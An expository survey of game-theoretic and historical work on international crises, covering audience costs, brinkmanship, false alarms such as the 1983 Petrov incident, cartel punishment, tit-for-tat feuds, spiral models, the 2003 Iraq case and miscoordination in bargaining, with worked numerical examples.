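Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then retreating. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two leaders in which these costs grow as the confrontation continues. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or hold out. A leader who backs down loses the prize and incurs the audience costs that have built up.

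Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and a war would leave each of them 50 worse off than if there had been no dispute. Retreating would leave A's leader worse off by 10 for each week the crisis has lasted, and B's leader by 5. On the first day both would rather retreat than fight. After five weeks, retreat would be as bad for A's leader as war, and from then on A won't back down. B reaches the same point after ten weeks. If both sides know all this, B gives up at once because it can foresee that A will reach that point first.

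In Fearon's full model, each leader knows only their own cost of war. Leaders who dread war tend to back down early, so those who remain look more and more resolved. Audience costs can therefore prevent a war, because a leader may learn in time to back down that the opponent really would fight. But learning takes time, and the leader's own audience costs rise in the meantime. If backing down becomes worse than fighting for both leaders before either has learned enough, they go to war.

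Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, kept Fearon's game but changed what the leaders are unsure about. In his version, each leader has some chance of being stubborn and never backing down, while flexible leaders can retreat or imitate the stubborn ones. If that chance is 20 percent in the example, then in equilibrium B gives up immediately 70 percent of the time, and every flexible B has given up by the end of the fifth week. A stubborn B remains, and 60 percent of the time it faces a flexible A that has not retreated and now attacks. So 12 percent of crises end with an attack by a leader who would have given up the prize on the first day to avoid a war.

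High audience costs work to A's advantage here. A flexible A can expect to gain 70 from the crisis, and a flexible B nothing. Özyurt's main finding is that this advantage can reverse. If the chance of stubbornness is 80 percent, A gives up immediately 10 percent of the time, while B never gives up immediately. Delay hurts A more than B, so A will wait only if B is dropping out quickly. If B stays in, it therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness faster than A does. With these payoffs, the advantage passes to B once the chance of stubbornness exceeds two-thirds.

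Fearon also argued that democracies are less likely to back down because their leaders answer to stronger audiences. Many researchers have studied this claim, but it rests on the assumption that democracies have higher audience costs, which doesn't follow from the model.

### Leaving something to chance

Audience costs do little to make a threat credible when carrying it out would be suicide. By the end of the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise nuclear attack, so no sane leader would choose nuclear war over backing down and losing face at home.

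Schelling proposed that a leader in this position could threaten to create a risk of disaster, a tactic he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Slantchev explains it with two people in a boat, neither of whom can swim. Neither would capsize the boat on purpose, so a threat to capsize it would not be believable. But one of them can start rocking it, and then an unexpectedly high wave might tip it over. The other has to decide how much rocking to put up with. Deliberately creating a shared danger is called brinkmanship.

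Slantchev's example is the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, when Soviet fighters flew dangerously close to Western transport planes. A British plane crashed after one such pass, killing everyone on board. Shooting at the transports would have been too provocative, but the Soviets could describe a collision as an accident. The tactic failed when the British sent escorts with orders to shoot down anything that seemed to threaten the transports.

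Leaders who would really fight have little reason to create only a partial risk of war. In Slantchev's model of such crises, they lose nothing by making war automatic if the other side refuses, because they would have fought anyway. A threat that leaves a way out is therefore a sign of weakness, so some irresolute leaders give up their way out too. This makes war more likely than when leaders sink costs, because leaders who were bluffing can no longer back down if the bluff fails.

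### Ten steps

Suppose two nuclear powers face the payoffs from the game of Chicken: 10 for the side that holds out, −10 for the side that gives way, and −100 for each in a disaster. Each day that neither gives way, the crisis moves up a step, and each step carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through ten steps without disaster is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 40 percent.

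Suppose a leader is considering one more step and will give way afterwards if the rival hasn't. The step carries a 5 percent chance of turning a loss of 10 into a loss of 100, which adds 4.5 to the average loss. If the leader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival will give way during the step, the average gain is 0.95 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, so the step is worth taking. The calculation is the same on the tenth day as on the first, because risks the leader has already survived don't affect it.

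The total looks very different from the start of the crisis. The last column below assumes the rival will certainly give way after the last step.

| Steps | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.7 |
| 3 | 14% | −5.7 |
| 4 | 19% | −10.4 |
| 10 | 40% | −34.1 |

Giving way on the first day would have meant a loss of 10, so four steps are already too many, even if victory is certain after the fourth.

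If the 30 percent estimate is right, the leader's reasoning at each step is sound and the crisis would probably end well before the tenth day. But both leaders may be relying on the same estimate, and then both are wrong, like the two drivers who each expected the other to swerve.

A leader can avoid this by learning from the rival's persistence. Suppose half of all rivals never give way and the other half have a 60 percent chance of giving way at each step. The first step then has a 30 percent chance of success. If the rival holds out, the leader should now think it 71 percent likely that this rival will never give way. The chance of success on the next step falls to 17 percent, below the 24 percent needed to justify taking it.

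Audience costs work against this lesson. If each step also adds 2 to a leader's loss from retreating, the leader needs a 31 percent chance of success to justify the first step, but only about 14 percent to justify another after ten. The leader's estimate of that chance can therefore fall by more than half and the next step can still be worthwhile.

Game theorists have formally modeled such contests, including Nalebuff in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) and Powell in a 1990 book on nuclear deterrence. Powell found that the side willing to run the higher risk doesn't always win. In the example, suppose one side would lose 150 in a disaster instead of 100, so that it needs a 37 percent chance of success to take a step. It will still hold out if it thinks its chance is 50 percent, while a rival willing to run more risk will give up at once if it puts its own chance at 10 percent.

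More recent work takes military strength into account. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a trade-off in which a state that uses more of its military power runs a greater risk of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes manage this trade-off with a limited conventional operation, if the operation can succeed within the state's own limits on escalation.

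### How dangerous was Cuba?

Real leaders don't know how much risk a step adds. In the example, a step with a 30 percent chance of success is worth taking only if its chance of disaster is below about 6 percent, so a small error in estimating that risk can change the decision.

Slantchev describes a much larger error in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade as the cautious response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. American intelligence believed that none of the missiles were operational, but some were. The Soviet Union had also sent 42,000 combat troops and tactical nuclear weapons, which local commanders might have used if the Americans had invaded. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew all this and was afraid of losing control. Kennedy was therefore putting far more pressure on Khrushchev than he realised. Slantchev thinks the risk was far greater than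 Kennedy would have accepted if he had known. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, thinks the major Cold War crises, including this one, were much less dangerous than most people believe. He argues that no state since 1945 has deliberately created a risk of accidental war to pressure an opponent, and he denies that the Soviet pilots over Berlin were doing so. He also says the Soviet Perimeter system never gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war. In his view, leaders are so afraid of being dragged into the wrong war that they keep a way out, and prefer sinking costs to tying their hands.

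Reiter's case rests partly on archives, which can show what leaders intended, and partly on how rarely wars have started by accident since 1945. The second kind of evidence is weaker, because even if ten crises each carried a 5 percent chance of war, there would be a 60 percent chance of all ten ending peacefully. And Khrushchev would have feared losing control whether or not anyone had planned the danger.

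### Do leaders tie their hands?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They concentrated on cases that should have suited the theory, such as the 1956 Suez crisis, which involved a clear ultimatum. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so that they could change course. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for an empty threat. They also found that voters' concern for national honour hardly depended on whether the leader had made a threat, and that authoritarian opponents didn't think about audience costs the way the theory requires.

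Even cases that seem to support the theory can be read another way. In 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which looks like a leader tying his hands. But Snyder and Borghard point out that the public and much of the cabinet were already demanding a hard line, and that Salisbury himself was inclined to be more flexible.

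The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in a 2012 study of great-power crises. He argued that democratic leaders avoid binding themselves in public, that opponents take little notice when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, accepts for many crises that other factors explain the outcomes better, but sees a tension between the first two claims. Leaders would have no reason to avoid public threats unless the threats bound them, and in that case opponents would have to be remarkably obtuse to keep ignoring them.

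Slantchev also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, made threats that aroused nationalist feeling, and settling for less did the government serious political harm. In 1878 nationalist feeling kept even Russia's autocratic government from making concessions until it was isolated and close to war with Britain. Leaders may therefore find their hands tied without having planned it.

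Trachtenberg's two claims can both be true, and that combination would be the most likely to produce an unwanted war. A threat could bind the leader who made it without convincing the opponent, just as the tenant's contract would bind her even if her landlord never opened the letter. Snyder and Borghard cite research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of the pressures on it. A leader who thinks this way could easily overlook an opponent's trouble at home, and one such mistake could be enough to start a war.

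The historical record is also a biased sample. Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, noted that leaders who would suffer badly from a failed bluff will avoid bluffing, so historians seldom see the worst consequences. According to the course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)*, Trachtenberg studied only crises that ended without war, which excludes any in which both sides became too committed to back down and fought.

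### Experiments and statistics

Experiments get around this problem by describing invented crises to voters. In 2007 Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved of a president who made a threat and didn't carry it out, even after Tomz accounted for their views on policy. Many gave the reasons the theory predicts, such as the president's inconsistency and loss of credibility. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey draws more attention to the broken threat than real news coverage might. When Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had the president explain that new information had made retreat wise, disapproval fell sharply. In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger objected that the earlier experiments had combined two reactions, since some people may blame the president for breaking a threat and others for making it at all.

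Voters' reactions matter to a crisis only if foreign leaders take them into account. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that both kinds of signal affected how resolved the members judged a leader to be. This is better evidence than a survey of the public, although politicians answering a questionnaire aren't under the pressures of a real crisis.

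Early statistical studies compared democracies with other states, assuming that democratic leaders face higher audience costs. A 2010 review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard datasets consisted mostly of cases in which leaders had made no relevant threat. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs separately for each country instead of assuming that democracies have higher ones. Higher costs make a country more likely to start a dispute, since it can count on standing firm and forcing its opponent to retreat. They also discourage others from challenging it, and the estimates imply that higher costs would make peace more common overall. This is compatible with the danger in Fearon's model, because tied hands can prevent some crises and still make the others harder to escape.

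The size of a signal's cost also matters. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested Fearon's two kinds of signal and two more, including instalment costs, such as the future expense of maintaining a military base abroad. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a costless one, and only a high-cost signal improved credibility. A party that sends a modest signal may therefore bear its cost without persuading anyone, and then feel that it has to go much further.

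The exception was what Quek calls reducible costs, which a party pays in advance but can recover by carrying out its threat. These made a threat more credible even when they were low. Suppose the tenant pays a lawyer a non-refundable $250 towards the $500 cost of suing. Suing would then cost her another $250 and recover her $300 deposit, leaving her $50 better off than if she dropped the matter. Her landlord has good reason to believe her, but if he still refuses to return the deposit, she will sue.

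## Misread signals, false alarms and accidents

A costly signal works only if the other side notices it and reads it correctly. A party that misperceives is mistaken about what the other side did, said or meant, and acts on that false belief. A country that makes a risky demand knowing the odds of a fight is justifiably uncertain about the outcome, but it has not misperceived anything, even if it is unlucky and a fight follows.

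In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) use "misunderstanding" for a related problem, in which one side doesn't know what the other has seen. This can do more damage than the original mistake, because a side can't correct a misreading it doesn't know about.

### Four kinds of mistake

Sometimes the target never understands the threat, or doesn't know which act would set it off. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives several examples in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982). Japan's leaders knew that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would keep fighting once he had beaten Poland. Theodore Roosevelt once threatened to send troops to Cuba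 if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought American troops would help their own side, so they began harassing Americans.

Jervis thinks such failures are common because leaders believe their own intentions are obvious. British and American statesmen knew their own outlook so well that they assumed Berlin and Tokyo knew it too. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible, but they didn't see that the North was willing to fight the war they were threatening.

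A threatener can also mistake compliance for defiance. Suppose the landlord sends the tenant a cheque for $300, but it gets lost in the post. When her deadline passes and no cheque has arrived, she sues him because she thinks he ignored her demand.

One side can also mistake a defensive or routine act for an attack. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a major escalation.

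Finally, harm can occur without anyone deciding on it, as when a plane crashes during a show of force or a hotheaded lieutenant starts a border skirmish. The other side then has to work out whether somebody gave an order. Such accidents don't always make things worse. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation, and Jervis thinks this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue, though he doesn't think such luck is common.

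### How much an alarm proves

A threatener who can't watch the target directly has to rely on a detector, such as a satellite, inspector or informant. Even with a very good detector, most alarms can be false.

Suppose a target defies a demand in one period out of 1,000, and a detector gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, whether the target has complied or not. Over 100,000 periods the results would look like this:

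| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Target defied** | 99 | 1 |
| **Target complied** | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 9 percent. A machine that punished the target after every alarm would punish a compliant target ten times as often as a defiant one. The detector is accurate, but compliance is so much more common than defiance that false alarms in 1 percent of the compliant periods outnumber true alarms in nearly all of the defiant ones.

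Whether to act on such an alarm depends on the harm each mistake would do. Under Acemoglu and Wolitzky's rule, a defender should retaliate only if the chance that the alarm is real is at least *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm from punishing an innocent target and *M* is the harm from letting a real offence pass. If *M* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10 percent, so an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real falls just short. Treating that alarm as 99 percent certain is a misperception, but retaliating with full knowledge of the odds because *M* is enormous is not.

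If a second, equally accurate detector also sounds the alarm, the chance that the offence is real rises from 9 to about 91 percent. This holds only if the two detectors fail independently; a second satellite adds little if the same reflection can fool both.

### September 1983

Soviet officers faced this problem shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three and a half weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

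Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had shown nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

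A rough calculation supports his reasoning. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm would then have had about a 1 percent chance of being real. The small number of missiles reported made a real attack even less likely, because a first strike would probably have involved hundreds. The radars, which worked on different principles from the system that gave the alarm, also did not confirm it.

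It is hard to say how close this came to war. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and if he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors and then the country's leaders would still have had to decide what to do. Much of what is publicly known also comes from what he and other officers remembered years later.

### Why a defender can't just ignore alarms

If most alarms are false, a defender might decide never to act on them, but an opponent that knew this could defy it without risk. In the game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse, neither permanent leniency nor automatic punishment can last. If the defender always ignored alarms, the opponent would always attack. The defender would then believe every alarm and respond, so attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

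Suppose the detector never misses an attack but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of peaceful periods, and the defender thinks retaliating without an attack is as bad as failing to retaliate after one. In equilibrium, the other side attacks about 1 percent of the time, so half the alarms are real. The defender retaliates after only some alarms, just often enough to remove the other side's incentive to attack. Half of its retaliation therefore hits a side that has not attacked, even though both sides understand the situation perfectly.

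If the false-alarm rate doubles to 2 percent, the rate of attacks also doubles, to about 2 percent, and retaliation becomes more frequent. Each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, so the other side can attack more often before the defender becomes suspicious enough to respond.

With several possible attackers, the defender may also punish the wrong one. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) call this mistake misidentification and distinguish it from false alarms and failures to detect an attack. All three are common in cyberattacks. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender will tend to blame it for any attack that is hard to trace. The defender then suspects the other countries less, so they can attack more often too.

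Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but some other improvements in detection weaken it. For example, a defender might retaliate after every alarm until engineers refine the alarm to distinguish "probable" attacks from "certain" ones, and then hold back when an attack is only probable. An attacker who expects many of its attacks to be classed as probable then has more reason to attack.

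### Punishing when everyone knows that nobody cheated

A party may have to carry out a threat even when it is sure the target is innocent. Economists worked this out by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm would earn more by secretly selling more than its share, so the others threaten to punish this with a price war.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output but cannot see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all stop limiting their output for a fixed time, then return to the agreement.

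Green and Porter give an example in which weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. To see how the threat of a price war deters cheating, suppose each firm earns 10 a week in normal times and 6 a week during a price war. Its long-run average is then 9.2 a week, so a price war costs it 32 relative to that average. Suppose also that a firm could gain 2 by cheating for one week, but would raise the chance of a price war from 2.5 to 10 percent. The added risk would cost it 7.5 percent of 32, or 2.4, which is more than it would gain by cheating.

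So no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out. When the price falls, they all know that weak demand is the reason, but they start the price war anyway. If they skipped the war whenever they were sure that nobody had cheated, they would skip it every time, and any firm could then cheat without risk. Once the war has begun, no firm can gain by limiting its output while the others don't.

The firms carry out their threat even though there is no misperception, private information about resolve or clash of demands. They accept an average loss of 0.8 a week to sustain an agreement that is worth 3.2 a week more to them than permanent competition. In earlier models, firms could detect cheating with certainty, so the threat of a price war always deterred it and price wars never happened.

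When the price falls, the firms would all gain by meeting and agreeing to skip the price war. But if they expected to do that, the threat of a war would no longer deter cheating, so the scheme depends on their being unable or unwilling to renegotiate. In this model price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart. Green and Porter think the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fits their assumptions well, and the figures in their example are close to Porter's estimates for that industry.

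### Feuds that begin with a mistake

A price war in this model ends after a fixed time. Retaliation can last much longer when it has no fixed end, as under a strategy called tit-for-tat. Two players repeatedly face the two prisoners' choice between cooperating and defecting. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

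Two such players would cooperate forever if neither of them ever made a mistake. Suppose A cooperates and B misreads this as a defection. B defects in the next round to punish A. A sees this as an unprovoked attack and defects in the round after that, but B has already gone back to cooperating. B then punishes A's defection, and they keep taking turns defecting. Only another mistake can change the pattern, and it may either restore cooperation or leave both players defecting in every round.

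If two players both use tit-for-tat and each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. In the long run, both players cooperate only a quarter of the time, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. Rarer mistakes don't improve the long-run average, because a feud started by one mistake also lasts longer before another ends it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, therefore found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even when errors are extremely rare.

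Molander proposed some unconditional generosity, which means sometimes cooperating after the other player has defected. If each player lets a quarter of all defections pass, a single misreading leads to an average of three retaliations before the feud ends. The other player still can't exploit this, because a deliberate defection gains 2 in one round but carries a 75 percent chance of losing 3 in the next.

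Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even faster against players who had.

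But Wu and Axelrod were studying errors in carrying out a choice, which the player who made them can often discover. If A cooperated and B misread the move as a defection, A doesn't know there is anything to be contrite about, so B has to be generous. Generosity is also easier when the stakes in each round are small. A government can overlook one border incident to see whether another follows, but it may not get another chance to respond after a nuclear attack.

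### Spirals and failed deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two ways misperception can lead to war. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but when one arms itself or makes threats, the other takes this as preparation for an attack and does the same. Each response seems to confirm the other side's fears. In the deterrence model, one state is aggressive and takes the other's concessions or silence as a sign that it can demand more.

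In both the spiral and deterrence models, war results from policies that a state wrongly expects to produce compliance, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. In a spiral, the state expects its threats to make a rival back down, but they frighten the rival instead. When deterrence fails, the state expects its concessions to satisfy the rival, but they encourage it. The two models therefore imply opposite policies, and following the wrong one can make war more likely.

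The same evidence often fits both a frightened state and one that wants to expand. Suppose A builds warships and B responds by building more. B would need the ships to defend itself if it were afraid, or to attack if it wanted to expand. Because the buildup is equally likely in either case, it doesn't help A tell which is true. Concessions may not settle the matter either, because an aggressive state might accept one quietly and wait.

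Historians also find it hard to tell misread signals from hostile intent. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, later blamed the First World War largely on arms programmes that each side had taken as hostile, as the spiral model describes. Those who think Germany wanted the war can explain the same programmes as preparation for it.

Leaders tend, for psychological reasons, to interpret the other side's actions as hostile. A's leaders know that their own ships are defensive and assume that B knows it too, so they see B's ships as an unprovoked threat. Once they have formed a view of B, they are slow to change it. The two sides may also disagree about when the conflict began. The historian Richard English, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, says of the Irish Republican Army that one side starts with the bomb and the other with the invasion that came before it.

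### Would rational parties see the error coming?

Sensible leaders who know that people misread peaceful acts might discount an apparently hostile one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd tested this idea with a formal version of the spiral model in which nobody has psychological biases. Each state is either normal, meaning it prefers peace if the other side is peaceful, or aggressive, meaning it is always hostile. Neither state knows which type the other is.

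Acemoglu and Wolitzky present a simple model of this kind. Suppose that, for a normal state, mutual peace is worth 1, mutual hostility 0, hostility towards a peaceful rival 0.5, and peace towards a hostile rival −2. If both states act at the same time, peace is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is aggressive is at most 20 percent. Two normal states that each put this chance at 25 percent will both choose hostility, although neither has misread anything.

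Now suppose one state acts first and the other responds to what it sees. Each state has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, and an observer mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one 5 percent of the time. If B sees a hostile act from A, it should raise its estimate that A is aggressive from 10 to about 69 percent, even after allowing for its own possible error. That is well above the 20 percent at which peace stops being worth the risk, so a rational B that misreads a peaceful act by A will respond with hostility.

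Kydd replied to pessimists that such tragedies should be rare. In this example, 19 percent of pairs include at least one aggressive state and end up in conflict. In another 4 percent, two normal states fight because of a misreading, and these cases make up about 18 percent of all conflicts. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, their share falls to about 2 percent. Most of the wars we see should then involve a state that really was aggressive.

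Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this conclusion depends on the game being played only once. Suppose A and B take turns to act first, and neither knows when the other has misread it. On the first turn, B misreads A's peaceful act as hostile. B is now 69 percent sure that A is aggressive, so it acts with hostility on its own turn. A knows that either side may have misread the other, but it still puts the chance that B is aggressive at about 53 percent, so it responds with hostility. B expected this response whether or not A was aggressive, so B learns nothing from it. Although both sides reason correctly at every step, they remain hostile forever.

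If both sides could see each misreading as it happened, they would eventually make peace. A would understand why B was hostile and would keep acting peacefully until B read A's actions correctly. Permanent conflict therefore requires a misunderstanding as well as a misperception.

Reducing errors may not help much by itself. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider groups that remember only the other side's latest act, such as successive generations in an ethnic conflict. These groups fall into feuds but periodically try peace again, because after enough time a feud is weak evidence of who is to blame. With the numbers above, they try again every six turns, and hostility occurs on about 16 percent of turns. If errors become ten times rarer, an apparently hostile act is much stronger evidence of bad intentions, so the groups wait 52 turns before trying again, and hostility falls only to about 12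 percent of turns. To get rid of conflict, the groups also have to trust each other more at the outset.

Kydd's work suggests that a state can reassure another by making a peaceful gesture that an aggressive state would find too risky. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested his model in laboratory experiments, note that there has been little empirical research on how states reassure each other. It also helps if a gesture is hard to misread. At the 1995 Rugby World Cup, Nelson Mandela wore the shirt of South Africa's national team, which many people associated with apartheid. White South Africans could hardly have taken that as a threat.

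### Iraq before 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, with sanctions to stay in place until it did. The United States later threatened to remove Saddam Hussein by force, and carried out that threat in March 2003, although Iraq no longer had the weapons the United States was looking for.

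After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Iraq's capability had essentially been destroyed in 1991. Saddam hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, and he wanted to look militarily strong to enemies at home and abroad. These findings rest partly on interviews with detained officials, many of whom feared prosecution and had reason to shift blame, but captured documents supported some of what they said. The Acronym Institute, in its introduction to excerpts from the group's *Comprehensive Report*, notes that the findings also confirmed chief UN inspector Hans Blix's statement in February 2003 that there was no evidence of remaining weapons or significant programmes.

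Iraq had made itself very hard to believe. It destroyed its weapons in secret, so it couldn't easily prove it. In 1995 it admitted it had hidden missiles and parts after the war but said it had destroyed those as well. The UN couldn't verify this and began more intrusive inspections. That August Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's summary of research on the case.

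Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains part of this by the incentives Iraq faced. Both further admissions and continued denial would have made the UN less likely to lift sanctions. Saddam also had trouble controlling his subordinates. Officials who were not following his orders may have been responsible for part of what looked from outside like a single policy of concealment.

Iraq's past cheating also made the inspectors' failure to find weapons weaker evidence that it had none. Suppose an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had only a 30 percent chance of finding them. After an inspection that found nothing, the official should still have been 86 percent sure. David Kay, the Survey Group's first leader, said in a 2003 statement reproduced by American Rhetoric that inspectors and intelligence agencies had been working from incomplete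 and often false Iraqi data.

Still, the United States was partly right to see Iraq as defiant. Iraq had complied with the most important demand, but the Iraq Survey Group found that it had evaded sanctions on a large scale and drawn up plans for missiles with ranges far beyond the permitted 150 kilometres.

Historians also disagree about whether American leaders were really waiting for Iraq to comply. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that President Bush and his advisers sincerely feared Iraqi weapons and links with terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jervis, who belonged to this school, saw little reason to doubt that they believed Iraq had the weapons. The other holds that the weapons were a pretext for a war to preserve and extend American dominance.

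The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the Duck of Minerva blog that the main aim of the Iraq War was to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power in Iraq's favour. On that view, the mistaken belief that Iraq had such a programme created an apparent reason for preventive war. An Iraqi promise not to build a bomb would have made little difference, but convincing proof that there was no programme might have removed the reason to attack.

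Proof would have mattered much less if Bush had already decided on war. Stieb describes a continuing dispute over whether the diplomacy of late 2002 and early 2003 was a real attempt to avoid an invasion or a way to justify a decision made earlier in 2002. Scholars have seen only a fraction of the documents that could settle it.

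## Incompatible demands when nothing is hidden

Two sides that know each other's strength, costs and resolve exactly, and misread nothing, can still end up in a fight through miscoordination. This happens when each holds out for the settlement it prefers because it expects the other to give way.

### Sixty or forty

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and each must demand either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's demand. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight, and each loses *L*.

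| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | −*L*, −*L* |

Both sides know everything in this table. As in Chicken, the stable outcomes are the two in which one side gives way. The even split isn't stable, because a party that expects the other to ask for 40 can gain 10 by asking for 60.

Let *q* be the chance, in A's view, that B will demand 60. If A demands 60, it can expect 60(1 − *q*) − *Lq*. If it demands 40, it can expect 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Demanding 60 is the better choice if

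*q* < 10 / (50 + *L*).

If a fight causes no loss beyond the forgone share, so that *L* is 0, A should demand 60 whenever it thinks the chance that B will also demand 60 is below 20 percent. If *L* is 950, the threshold is 1 percent. A needs much more confidence when a fight is more destructive, but the higher demand can still be rational. With *L* at 950, if A is 99.5 percent sure that B will demand 40, it can expect about 55 from demanding 60 and about 50 from demanding 40. If B is just as sure that A will demand 40, both demand 60 and each loses 950.

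### Why rationality doesn't settle it

Knowing that B is rational is not enough for A to work out what B will demand. Suppose A expects B to demand 40, because it thinks B expects A to demand 60, because it thinks B thinks A expects B to demand 40, and so on. Each step in this chain is a sensible response to the one before. But B can reason the same way with the roles reversed and conclude that A will demand 40.

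The economist Douglas Bernheim called choices that such a chain can support "rationalizable". In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), he argued that rationality alone can't rule out any of them and doesn't require anyone to play a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both parties are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. According to the survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, this eliminates only strongly dominated choices, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other party does, and any that become dominated once those are gone. This rules out staying silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it rules out nothing here, since 60 is the best reply to 40 and 40 to 60.

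DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that even if both sides try to play the same equilibrium, their beliefs may lead them to choose strategies from different equilibria. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because B's choice depends on what B expects A to do, which is what A is trying to work out.

Talking beforehand may not help either. Unless A can bind itself to its demand, its announcement is cheap talk. Whatever A plans to demand, it wants B to ask for 40, so it will announce a demand of 60.

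### Higher stakes and small errors

Like Chicken, the game also has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Each demands 60 with probability 10/(50 + *L*), which makes the other side indifferent between its two demands. They clash with probability 100/(50 + *L*)², so clashes cost each side an average of

100*L* / (50 + *L*)².

This average loss rises until *L* reaches 50 and then falls, because beyond that point the parties' growing caution reduces the chance of a fight faster than the damage from a fight increases. The last column below gives the average loss if each side instead demands 60 one time in ten, whatever the stakes.

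| *L* | Chance that each demands 60 in equilibrium | Average loss from clashes in equilibrium | Average loss if each demands 60 one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 450 | 2% | 0.18 | 4.5 |
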